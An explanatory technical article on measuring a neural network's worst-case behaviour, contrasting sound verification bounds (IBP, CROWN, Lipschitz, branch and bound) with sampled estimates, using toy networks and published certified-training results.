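# Sound Bounds and Statistical Estimates of a Model's Worst-Case Behaviour

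## What does it mean to measure a model's worst case?

The worst-case behaviour of a machine-learning model is the worst result it gives on any input from a stated set. It matters when a single bad output does serious harm, and when somebody may deliberately search for one. Researchers can either prove a bound, which is a number that the true value cannot pass, or estimate the value by running the model on a sample of inputs. A bound and an estimate may look alike, but they support different conclusions.

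Any such measurement starts from a set of allowed inputs and a score s(x) that grows as the model behaves worse on input x. The worst-case quantity is the largest score in the set:

M = max s(x) over all allowed inputs x.

Suppose a car-park machine calculates a fee from the length of stay, in whole minutes up to 24 hours, so there are 1,440 possible stays. It charges the right fee for all of them except a stay of exactly 1,440 minutes, where it charges £50 too much. With the overcharge as the score, M is £50. If every length of stay is equally common, the average overcharge is about 3.5 pence, and the chance that a customer pays too much is 1 in 1,440, or 0.07%. That chance is a violation probability, meaning the probability that an input from a stated distribution violates the property of interest, which here is that nobody pays too much. The average and the violation probability both depend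 on how common each length of stay is, so both would be higher next to an airport where many drivers stay exactly a day. M would still be £50, because it depends on which stays the machine accepts, however common they are.

In image classification, the allowed inputs are usually slightly altered versions of one picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took a picture x with correct label y and a set S of permitted changes δ, none of which alters any pixel's value by more than a small fixed amount. Their worst-case quantity is the maximum over S of the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), where θ is the model's weights and the loss is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over unaltered pictures. Mądry and colleagues proposed minimising the average of this maximum instead, because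 a small maximum guarantees that no permitted change fools the network. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call the same maximum the "worst-case loss".

The same score can define both M and a violation probability. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the margin, which is the highest raw score among the wrong classes minus the raw score of the right class. A margin of zero or more means that some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. The worst-case quantity is the largest margin over all permitted changes, and the violation probability is the chance that the margin is zero or more when the change is drawn from a stated noise distribution.

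The same network can do well under random noise and fail under a deliberate search for harmful changes. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, after ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. It labelled 94.85% of the test pictures correctly. When they added uniform random noise of radius 0.03 to those pictures, the label stayed right 97.64% of the time. Under AutoAttack, a set of programs that search for harmful changes, accuracy was 0.0%. The noise figure is a share of random draws and the attack figure is a share of pictures, so the difference between them does not measure a drop in a single quantity. The noise figure also depends on the size and type of noise. At radius 0.12, it was 47.07% for uniform noise, 30.6% for Gaussian noise and 29.79% for Laplace noise.

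Researchers disagree about which quantity is worth measuring. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary for large models in benign settings, where it is enough to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues similarly for robustness to most perturbations rather than all, on the ground that training against the worst case is overly conservative. Both arguments are reasonable when the noise occurs naturally. But an attacker can choose inputs instead of sampling them from the noise distribution, so a failure rate of one in a billion offers little protection if the attacker can work out which input fails. Zhao accepts this and considers the worst-case view appropriate for security.

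Zhao also lists three forms of worst-case question: whether any harmful change exists within a given radius, how large the radius can get before one does, and which change does the most damage. All three can be answered from M. To find out whether a harmful change exists, we compare M with a threshold. Increasing the radius only adds inputs, so M cannot fall, and the largest safe radius is where M reaches the threshold.

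### Presence and absence

Any score above a fixed threshold t counts as a violation. A claim of presence is that at least one allowed input produces a violation, while a claim of absence is that every allowed input scores t or below.

A single input can prove that a model is capable of bad behaviour, if someone has run the model on that input and observed the behaviour. Such an input is called a witness. Nobody has to trust the method that found it, because anyone can run the model on it again. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between programs that verify neural networks, has a rule based on this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers generally do not know the right answer to a problem in advance. When two programs disagree, a reported violation therefore counts as correct only if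 it comes with a valid counterexample.

A single example can't prove that harmful behaviour is absent, and even after a thousand harmless inputs, the next one could cause harm. In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing software can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds a qualification that Dijkstra himself made, which is that if a function has finitely many inputs, testing them all is a proof. For the car-park machine, this would take 1,440 runs.

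For images, the qualification doesn't help in practice. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and Tjeng and colleagues let every pixel move by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with only 256 shades of grey, each pixel has at least 26 possible values, which gives more than 10^1,100 allowed versions of a single digit. A proof that no harmful change exists has to cover all of them together, for instance by passing whole ranges of pixel values through the network instead of single pictures. For one MNIST classifier, Tjeng and colleagues found a harmful change for 4.38% of the test digits and proved that none exists for the rest.

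### Sound bounds and complete verifiers

Most of the time nobody knows M exactly, and the work consists of closing in on it from above and below. A sound upper bound U is a number with a proof that it is at least M. A witness supplies a sound lower bound L, namely its own score, since the maximum cannot be smaller than a score that some allowed input reaches. So

L ≤ M ≤ U,

and the difference U − L is the gap. Both sides appear in training as well as in testing. Tjeng and colleagues point out that adversarial training, which feeds a network the harmful inputs that a search has found, minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimises an upper bound.

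Soundness is a property of the method. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) defines a verification algorithm as sound if it produces only genuine counterexamples and valid proofs, and as complete if, for any network, it produces one or the other in finite time. A method can be sound without being complete. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), a complete verifier can compute exact bounds on the network's output, whereas a sound but incomplete one computes bounds that are valid but too wide. Because of the extra width, the incomplete verifier fails to prove some properties that hold, which *FAME* (2026) describes as a "don't know" state.

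Completeness also assumes unlimited time. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and settles only some questions, although a longer limit lets it settle more. VNN-COMP therefore accepts "unknown" as well as "holds" and "violated". A correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150, so a verifier needs fifteen correct answers to make up for one mistake.

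Papers define "complete" differently. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) define a complete verifier as one that returns "true" whenever the property is true. A program that searches for a bad input and answers "true" when it finds none is complete by this definition, because it will find none if none exist. It is also unsound, because it answers "true" even when a bad input exists but the search misses it. Boetius and colleagues' definition excludes such a program because a failed search is neither a counterexample nor a proof. Their definition is the safer one to keep in mind when reading a verdict.

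A certificate is a sound bound that settles the question asked. It may overstate how bad M is, but it never understates it as long as its assumptions hold.

### Estimates, confidence and the direction of error

An estimate is a number meant to be close to the true value, and it may be too high or too low. Statisticians usually attach an interval to it, with a confidence level. NIST's *What are confidence intervals?*, a page in the American standards agency's handbook, explains that if many people sampled the same population and each computed a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The percentage describes the procedure, and someone with only one interval cannot tell whether it contains the true value. ASTM, which publishes technical standards, says that at 95% confidence there is a 5% risk that the method did not capture the truth.

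A sound bound is one-sided, meaning it can err in only one direction. The upper bound U may be far too high but never too low, and the reverse holds for the lower bound L. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same asymmetry in sound verifiers, which never miss a violation but may raise false alarms. An estimate is two-sided, because it can err in either direction.

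Statisticians use "one-sided" differently. NIST describes a one-sided confidence interval as one that brackets the true value only from above or only from below. If a thousand laboratories each compute a 95% upper confidence bound on the same quantity, about fifty of those bounds will lie below the truth. The Clopper–Pearson bound on a failure rate is of this kind. A sound upper bound never lies below the truth. Confidence bounds from random samples also usually concern an average or a violation probability, and either can be tiny while M is large. Boetius and colleagues call methods "probably sound" if their proofs are valid only with a chosen probability. Such methods are faster, but for high-risk applications Boetius and colleagues still prefer bounds that hold with certainty.

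With a threshold t, the possible situations are these:

| What is known | Does some allowed input score above t? | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| U is below t | No. Absence is proved. | A proof that covers every allowed input |
| L is above t | Yes. Presence is proved. | One input that anyone can check |
| U is above t and L is below t | Open | Nothing yet: a lower U or a better witness could settle it |
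| An estimate near t, with its confidence interval | Not proved either way | A sample, and a procedure that fails at a stated rate |

The size of the gap between L and U does not decide which row applies. With t = 1.5, bounds of L = 0.2 and U = 1.4 leave M very uncertain but prove that there is no violation, whereas bounds of L = 1.49 and U = 1.51 locate M to within 0.02 but don't settle whether there is one. The conclusion in the last row holds even if the whole interval lies below t. Such an interval is evidence, at the stated confidence, that there is no violation, and a reader may reasonably act on it, but it does not rule one out.

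### Two toy networks

Two very small networks make the difference concrete. Both take a single number x between −1 and 1, both have their own output as the score, and the threshold for both is 1.5. They consist of ReLUs (rectified linear units), a standard building block of neural networks. A ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one by zero:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

The plain network has two of them:

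f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Only the left term is active for positive x, and only the right term for negative x, so the output is the distance of x from zero. The output reaches its maximum, M = 1, at both ends of the range, and no allowed input violates the threshold.

The spiked network, g, adds a bump made of three more ReLUs:

g(x) = f(x) + (2/w) [ReLU(x − 0.3 + w) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.3) + ReLU(x − 0.3 − w)], with w = 10⁻⁶.

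All three new terms are zero up to x = 0.3 − w. The leftmost term then rises with slope 2/w, so the bump reaches a height of 2 at x = 0.3. There the middle term turns the rise into an equally steep fall, and beyond x = 0.3 + w the rightmost term keeps the sum of the three at zero. The bump is therefore a triangle of height 2 on a base two millionths wide, and g and f are identical everywhere else. At x = 0.3 the plain network gives 0.3, so the spiked one reaches its maximum, M = 2.3, which violates the threshold.

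A real network may have a spike even though nobody built one into it. Mądry and colleagues ran a gradient-based search from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures, and the maxima it reached had very similar losses, with no outliers. They noted that this does not rule out isolated maxima with much larger losses.

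## How can a bound cover every input without testing every input?

The gradient search that Mądry and colleagues ran looked at one input at a time, so it could miss a narrow spike. A proof works with whole sets of values. It starts from the set of allowed inputs and computes, layer by layer, a simple set that contains every value the layer can produce. Researchers call such a set a relaxation, and it usually also contains values the layer can't produce. The largest value in the final set is a sound upper bound U, because the set includes every output the network can give, and extra values can raise its maximum but never lower it. The computation time depends on the size of the network, so a box that holds 10^1,100 versions of a digit takes no longer to process than a box that holds ten. However, the extra values may push U far above M.

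### Interval bound propagation

The simplest relaxation is a box, which gives every neuron its own range of values. Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes the box through the network one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its centre μ and its radius r. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a constant b, which changes the two numbers as follows:

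μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The centre goes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radii's contributions add up whatever the signs of the weights, because in the worst case each input is at the end of its range that moves the sum furthest. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so it maps the range [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

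In the plain toy network, x has centre 0 and radius 1. The first layer has weights 1 and −1, so both x and −x have the range [−1, 1], and after the ReLUs both neurons have the range [0, 1]. The last layer adds these two neurons, each with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, which gives centre 1 and radius 1, so the output lies in [0, 2] and U = 2. The property holds because M is 1 and the threshold is 1.5, but this bound can't prove it because U is above the threshold.

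An output of 2 would require both neurons to equal 1, so x would have to be both 1 and −1. The box includes this impossible combination because it has a separate range for each neuron and no information about how they vary together.

The same thing happens again at every further layer. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a network with two inputs, x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3:

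a = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂)

c = ReLU(4a − 2b), d = ReLU(2a + b)

output = −2c + d

IBP bounds a within [0, 7], b within [0, 18], c within [0, 28] and d within [0, 32], so the output lies in [−56, 32]. The true range is about [−33, 18.9]. An output of 32 would require a = 7 and b = 18 at the same input, but a reaches 7 only at x₁ = 2 and b reaches 18 only at x₁ = −2.

Some of the lost dependence is easy to recover. For a classifier, we need to bound the margin, which is the difference between two scores. Suppose a neuron h lies between 0 and 10, the right class scores h + 1, and a wrong class scores h. If we bound the scores separately, the right class could score as low as 1 and the wrong class as high as 10, which would put the wrong class 9 ahead. Subtracting the formulas first shows that the wrong class is always 1 behind. Gowal and colleagues do this by merging the last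 linear layer with the difference before they bound it. The trick doesn't extend to earlier layers, because the ReLUs between them prevent the layers from being merged.

### Linear relaxation

Formulas cancel easily when they are linear, so the next idea is to enclose each ReLU between straight lines. Take a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output is simply z, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. Both are already linear. Otherwise the range includes zero, where the graph bends. The graph is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never runs below it. The line from (l, 0) to (u, u) therefore gives an upper bound:

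ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower bounds are ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. These two lines and the upper line enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph over this range.

In the plain toy network, both ReLUs have inputs between −1 and 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper bounds are

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

and adding them gives

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

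The x cancels, so U = 1 for the whole range. This is below 1.5, which proves the property immediately, and it equals M, so the bound cannot be tighter. IBP started from the same two ranges but replaced x with numbers before adding the neurons, so the x terms could not cancel.

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) are the two best-known methods that extend this to deep networks. Such methods are called LiRPA, for linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis. They first need l and u for every neuron, which IBP can supply. CROWN then works backwards from the output, replacing the ReLUs with lines one layer at a time until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line for neurons with positive coefficients and a lower line for those with negative coefficients. CROWN picks a single lower line αz for each neuron, with α between 0 and 1, so that it can compute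 the bound by substitution. Using both lower sides of the triangle would require solving a linear program, which is slower.

In Marzari and colleagues' network, c has a negative coefficient. With α = 0 its lower line is zero, so −2c is at most 0. The input of d is never negative, so d is exactly 2a + b. The upper lines for a and b are (7/12)(2x₁ + x₂ + 5) and (9/14)(−3x₁ + 4x₂ + 10), and substituting them gives

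output ≤ 0.40x₁ + 3.74x₂ + 12.26.

The right-hand side is largest at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, where it is 24.3, compared with IBP's upper bound of 32. Raising x₁ increases a and decreases b, so most of its effect cancels. The lower bound also improves, from −56 to −42. CROWN therefore proves that the output stays below 25, which IBP does not. The output also stays below 20, but neither method proves this. Each ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative adds some slack, which carries through to later layers.

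Verifiers still use linear bounds of this kind. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that the leading complete verifiers, which split a problem into parts and bound each part, have converged on passing pairs of linear bounds through the network. One of them, α,β-CROWN, builds directly on CROWN.

### Lipschitz bounds

Another way to cover many inputs at once is to limit how fast the output can change. A function's Lipschitz constant K is the smallest number such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K times d. If an input x₀ has score s(x₀), then no input within a distance of

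(t − s(x₀))/K

can score above the threshold t. This distance is a safe radius. The plain toy network has slope 1 or −1 everywhere, so K = 1. At x = 0 its score is 0 and the safe radius is 1.5, which covers the whole range from −1 to 1. One run of the network, together with the value of K, proves the property.

K is hard to compute exactly for a real network, but an upper bound on K is enough for a proof. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. No layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by more than its norm, and a ReLU doesn't stretch it at all, so the product is sound. In the plain toy network, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long. The second layer adds the two numbers, which can also lengthen a pair by a factor of up to √2. The product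 is 2, twice the true value of K, so the radius around 0 that can be proved safe shrinks to 0.75.

The product is loose because it assumes that every layer reaches its maximum stretch at the same input. The second layer stretches most when both neurons rise together, which never happens in this network. In one dimension, a few more runs compensate for the loose bound. With K ≤ 2, the safe radius at x = 0.75 and at x = −0.75 is 0.375, so three runs cover the whole range. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, covering the input space would take an astronomical number of runs.

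A sound bound on K must account for any spike. The spiked network's output rises with a slope of 2,000,001 just before x = 0.3, so every sound bound on its K is at least that large. The safe radius such a bound gives around x = 0 is therefore less than a millionth.

The product bound gets much looser with depth. Fifty layers that each have a norm of 3 give a product of about 7 × 10²³. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product with slopes measured on data. In a toy example, they trained a small ReLU classifier on points from a square. The steepest slope at any training point was 135.8, the steepest among a million points spread over the square was 144.2, and the product bound was 389.1. For ResNet50, a much deeper image classifier, the product exceeded the steepest measured slope by about 40 orders of magnitude.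 The product was around 10²⁷ even before training. They computed no such bound for a vision transformer, because its attention layers multiply parts of the input with each other and so have no finite norm to include in the product.

Khromov and Singh conclude that the measured slopes are much closer than the product is to the constant that matters on realistic inputs. Their best evidence comes from ResNet18, where they blended the 1,000 pictures with the steepest slopes and found that the slopes at the blends were less than twice as steep. This makes it very plausible that nearly all of the product is overestimate. But a slope measured at sampled points is only a lower bound on K, since there may be a steeper place between them, so a safe radius computed from it is not guaranteed to be safe.

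Semidefinite methods look for a better upper bound by treating the layers together. The best known is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues proposed in 2019. It uses the fact that a ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and never further. Suppose x changes by d in the plain toy network, and the outputs of the two ReLUs change by p and q. The inputs of the ReLUs change by d and −d, so

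p² ≤ pd and q² ≤ −qd.

The output changes by p + q, and its square is

(p + q)² = 2(p² + q²) − (p − q)² ≤ 2(p − q)d − (p − q)² = d² − (p − q − d)² ≤ d².

So the output never changes by more than d, which gives K = 1, the exact value, whereas the product of the norms gave 2. In this proof we multiplied both inequalities by 2 before adding them. In a larger network there is an inequality for every neuron, and we search for the multipliers that give the smallest K by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices. Such programs become slow to solve as the number of neurons grows. Khromov and Singh therefore avoided the tighter methods, which would have limited their study to small datasets such as MNIST, or CIFAR-10 at most.

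The product of norms remains in use because it takes little compute. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes the check for a classifier, which requires the winning class to lead every other class by more than the Lipschitz constant of that lead times the permitted change in the input. The constant is the same for all inputs, so a program computes it once and then needs only milliseconds per input. Murray certified inputs from a test set of 500,000 in this way and reports that recent work applies such checks to models with billions of parameters. Programs can only approximate a spectral norm, and the common method, power iteration, approaches it from below. Even a slight underestimate of the norm makes the safe radius slightly too large, so a sound certifier needs a method that approaches the norm from above.

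### What "unknown" means

A method returns "unknown" when it ends with U above the threshold and has no witness. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can happen even when the property holds. It happens when IBP bounds the plain toy network, because the verdict depends on the relaxation as well as on the network.

A bound can never clear a network that violates the property, but for many networks it also fails to clear nearly all safe inputs. An "unknown" result is then almost no evidence of a violation. De Palma trained a CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially, allowing each colour value to move by up to 2 steps out of 255. On 73.26% of the test pictures, AutoAttack found no change that fooled the classifier. A verifier with up to ten minutes per picture proved only 1.2% of the first 500 safe. Roughly seven pictures in ten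 therefore have neither a known failure nor a proof.

Some papers count a picture against the network when the verifier runs out of time. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) give their own adversarially trained networks a certified accuracy of about 0, because the verifier proved none of the first ten pictures robust within 1,000 seconds each. Gowal and colleagues count a picture as attackable if their solvers time out, and they warn that this may make their error rates too high. Both figures give a sound upper limit on how often the network fails, but the actual failure rate may be far lower.

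### Networks trained for verification

The slack in a bound depends on the network's weights, so training can reduce it. Gowal and colleagues ran IBP inside the training loop. For each picture, they computed IBP's lower bound on the right class's score and its upper bound on every other class's score, then trained the network to pick the right class even with those scores. They began with ordinary training and no permitted change, then gradually increased both the size of the change and how much the worst-case scores counted in training. The IBP bound is usually loose, but this training made it tight. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the share of pictures without a proof of the right label fell to 8.05%, from the previous best of 19.32%.

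IBP is the loosest relaxation, yet it works better for training networks than tighter ones. De Palma attributes this to IBP bounds changing smoothly as the weights change, while tighter bounds change abruptly and make training harder. The leading training methods are therefore still based on IBP, and linear relaxation is used afterwards to check the trained network.

Since about 2022, the best methods have combined IBP with adversarial training. A typical loss is a weighted average of the adversarial loss, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the IBP loss, which is an upper bound. This average can fall above or below the true worst-case loss, so it can't certify the network, but a sound verifier checks the network separately after training. The two newest methods here, De Palma's CC-Dist and Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT, also train the network to imitate an adversarially trained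 "teacher" of the same design.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results as percentages. "Accuracy" is the share of unaltered pictures the network labels correctly, and "certified" is the share for which a verifier proved that no permitted change alters the correct label. The adversarial figures are for De Palma's teachers, whose certified shares are based on only the first 500 pictures.

| Training method | Accuracy (change 2/255) | Certified (change 2/255) | Accuracy (change 8/255) | Certified (change 8/255) |
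|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.23 | 1.2 | 78.16 | 0.0 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 | 64.43 | 55.18 | 35.05 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

These networks have much tighter bounds. The true share of pictures that withstand every permitted change lies between the certified share and the share that survives attack. For AD-CERT, that range is 65.08% to 68.39% at 2/255 and 35.84% to 36.69% at 8/255. For De Palma's teacher at 2/255, it is roughly 1% to 73%.

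CC-Dist is less accurate than its teacher on ordinary pictures, by about 7 percentage points at 2/255 and about 23 at 8/255. It is also somewhat less resistant to attack, with 70.62% of pictures surviving AutoAttack at 2/255, compared with the teacher's 73.26%. The method works well on easy tasks such as MNIST, where, with changes of up to 0.1, AD-CERT labels 99.25% of the digits correctly, compared with its teacher's 99.47%, and certifies 98.53%. It is still a long way from practical use on hard tasks such as ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, where CC-Dist labels 28.62% correctly and certifies 14.12%, even though each colour value may change by only 1/255.

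SortNet uses the Lipschitz approach. None of its layers can stretch distances, so the product of the layers' constants stays at 1 however deep the network is. It has the highest certified share at 8/255 but does far worse than the newer methods at 2/255. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit at the larger radius. Progress at that radius has been slow. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% of pictures at 8/255, less than 4 points below AD-CERT.

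Small differences in the table are weak grounds for preferring one method, because each method has settings that trade accuracy for certified share, and a paper usually reports only one choice. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched the settings of several methods automatically and compared the whole trade-off curves. They often found settings that beat the published ones on both measures, which means the methods had originally been tuned poorly. They conclude that recent advances are much smaller than reported, especially for larger input changes. No method was best along the whole curve. SABR, which applies IBP to a small box around a harmful input, generally did best where accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP, which uses the weighted average described above, gave stronger guarantees.

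## What does more computation buy a sound bound?

If IBP or CROWN returns "unknown", a verifier with time left can switch to a tighter relaxation, which excludes more of the values that the network can't produce, or divide the allowed inputs into parts and bound each part separately. Dividing helps because a relaxation is usually tighter on a smaller set. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout a part is linear there, so a linear bound can match it exactly.

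### Branch and bound

The standard way of dividing is branch and bound. To decide whether M exceeds the threshold t, a verifier goes through these steps:

1. Compute a sound upper bound for the whole input set. If it is t or below, the property holds.
2. Run the network on a few inputs from the set, such as its midpoint or the result of an attack. An input that scores above t is a witness, and the search ends.
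3. Otherwise, split the set into two parts and bound each part.
4. Set aside every part whose bound is t or below, because it can't contain a violation.
5. If no part is left, the property holds. Otherwise, take the part with the highest bound and go back to step 2.

U is the largest bound among all the parts, including those set aside. It can never rise, because a bound that holds for a set also holds for both of its halves. If a new calculation on one half gives a looser bound, as can happen when CROWN picks a less suitable lower line, the program keeps the old one. L, the best score found so far, can never fall. L ≤ M ≤ U holds whenever we stop the search. To find M itself, we use L in place of t, set aside every part whose bound is no higher than L, and stop when the gap between U and L is small enough. Researchers have also adapted the loop to violation probabilities and to text.

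The plain toy network needs only one split to prove the property. On the range from −1 to 1, IBP gave U = 2, which is above the threshold of 1.5. If we split the range at 0, x lies in [0, 1] on the right half and −x lies in [−1, 0]. The first ReLU is then at most 1 and the second is exactly 0, so the output is at most 1. The left half has the same bound by symmetry, so U falls to 1, which equals M and is below the threshold. If we split at 0.6 instead, both ReLUs can still be positive on the left part. IBP gives 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 there, which is still above the threshold, so the verifier has to split again.

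### Closing in on the spike

The spiked network violates the threshold, so a complete verifier has to find a violating input inside a spike two millionths wide. IBP gives U ≈ 2.8 million over the whole range. It combines the largest values of the two positive terms in the bump with the smallest value of the negative term, then multiplies by 2/w, which is two million. Linear bounds with the best slopes give about 1.8 million.

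The linear bounds improve quickly once the verifier starts halving the range. To the left of the spike, the bump's three ReLUs are all zero. To the right of it, they are all active, and the expression in the square brackets becomes

(x − 0.3 + w) − 2(x − 0.3) + (x − 0.3 − w) = 0.

Linear bounds express each step of the calculation in terms of x, so they cancel the bump exactly on any part where the input to each of the three ReLUs keeps its sign. Each halving therefore leaves only the part around the spike open. After 20 halvings, that part is 1.9 millionths wide. Its midpoint, about 0.3000002, is the first to violate the threshold, with a network output of 1.92. After the 21st halving, U is 2.3000002, compared with a true maximum of 2.3. The verifier has then bounded only 43 parts, the original range and two for each halving.

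IBP can't cancel the bump in this way. On a part [a, b] to the right of the spike, its upper bound for the bump is

(2/w) [(b − 0.3 + w) − 2(a − 0.3) + (b − 0.3 − w)] = 4(b − a)/w,

although the bump is zero there. The rest of the network adds up to b, so IBP can set the part aside only if b + 4(b − a)/w is at most 1.5. Near x = 1 this requires a width of 0.125 millionths or less. With repeated halving, clearing everything between the spike and x = 1 takes about 4.8 million final parts, or about 9.7 million if we count the larger ones that IBP had to split on the way. A computer can do this in one dimension, but if a second input needed equally fine splitting, there would be more than 20 trillion final parts.

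### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

If a network has n inputs, halving the range of each input once turns one box into 2^n boxes. That is 32 boxes for five inputs and about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. The number of boxes the verifier has to examine depends on the bounds. Narrowing every input to the width of the spike takes about 21n splits if the verifier can always discard one of the two halves, but can produce up to 2^(21n) boxes if it can discard nothing. A tighter bound takes longer to compute for each box, but it can save far more time by letting the verifier discard boxes earlier.

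The verifier can instead split on the neurons. It picks a ReLU whose input z can have either sign and treats z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases. On the spiked network, four such splits are enough, at 0, 0.3 − w, 0.3 and 0.3 + w, because the graph bends only at these points. The network is linear on each of the five pieces, so the bounds are exact and U = 2.3. Halving the range took 21 splits because the midpoints only gradually approached these bends.

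Whatever the number of inputs, k undecided ReLUs give up to 2^k cases. Once every ReLU has a fixed sign, the network is linear and a linear program finds its exact maximum, so the search is complete for ReLU networks. But in the worst case, doubling the computation lets a verifier fix only one more neuron in every open case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier, PyRAT, that splits on inputs for small problems and on neurons for larger ReLU networks.

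The order of the splits also matters. Before each split, an early method by Bunel and colleagues computes quick bounds for the possible parts and chooses the split with the tightest ones. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) calls this smart branching.

A split on a neuron cuts the input box along a slanted surface, so the remaining set is no longer a box. β-CROWN (Wang et al., 2021) handles this with a multiplier β. Suppose h(x) is an upper bound on the output and the split gives the case z(x) ≥ 0. Then h(x) + βz(x) is also an upper bound in this case for any β ≥ 0, because βz(x) isn't negative. For example, let h(x) = −3x on the range from −1 to 1, with z(x) = x. The maximum of h over the whole range is 3, at x = −1, which is outside the case x ≥ 0. With β = 3, the bound becomes −3x + 3x = 0 everywhere, and 0 is the true maximum of h for x ≥ 0. The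 verifier can therefore keep the original box and search for the β that gives the lowest bound.

### Tighter relaxations and the convex barrier

Choosing better lines tightens a relaxation with the least computation. CROWN's lower line αz is valid for any α between 0 and 1, and α-CROWN adjusts α for every neuron by following the gradient of the bound. On the whole range of the spiked network, setting α = 0 for the bump's middle ReLU gives U ≈ 2.8 million, the same as IBP, while the best value, α = 0.35, gives 1.8 million. Every α tried yields a sound bound, so this search can also stop at any time.

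Even the full triangle around each ReLU gives no less than 1.8 million here. The same limit shows up in a simpler function,

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Each ReLU has an input between −2 and 2, so IBP bounds each one by 2 and their sum by 4. The upper lines of the triangles are (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. They add up to x₁ + 2, which gives U = 3. The true maximum is 2, because the first ReLU reaches 2 only at x₂ = 1 and the second only at x₂ = −1. The triangle is the smallest convex shape around a single ReLU, so no method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex shape can get below 3.

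Salman and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much this limit matters in practice. They showed that the linear-programming relaxations known at the time all fit into one framework, which relaxes each neuron separately. They then solved the tightest relaxation in this framework exactly, rather than using the fast approximations, for ordinary and robustly trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This took more than 22 CPU-years. The exact solutions didn't significantly narrow the gap between the faster verifiers and a gradient attack, so better optimisation of the same relaxation was unlikely to help much.

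Later methods got past the barrier by dropping the restriction to single neurons. A multi-neuron relaxation encloses several ReLUs together. For the function h, the two ReLUs always satisfy

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ x₁ + 1.

The left side is convex, so we only need to check the four corners of the input square, where both sides are 2 if x₁ = 1 and both are 0 if x₁ = −1. Adding this inequality lowers U from 3 to 2. It is a cutting plane, an extra inequality that every real output satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. GCP-CROWN (2022) brought general cutting planes into bound propagation, and BICCOS (2024) derives them from cases that branch and bound has already closed.

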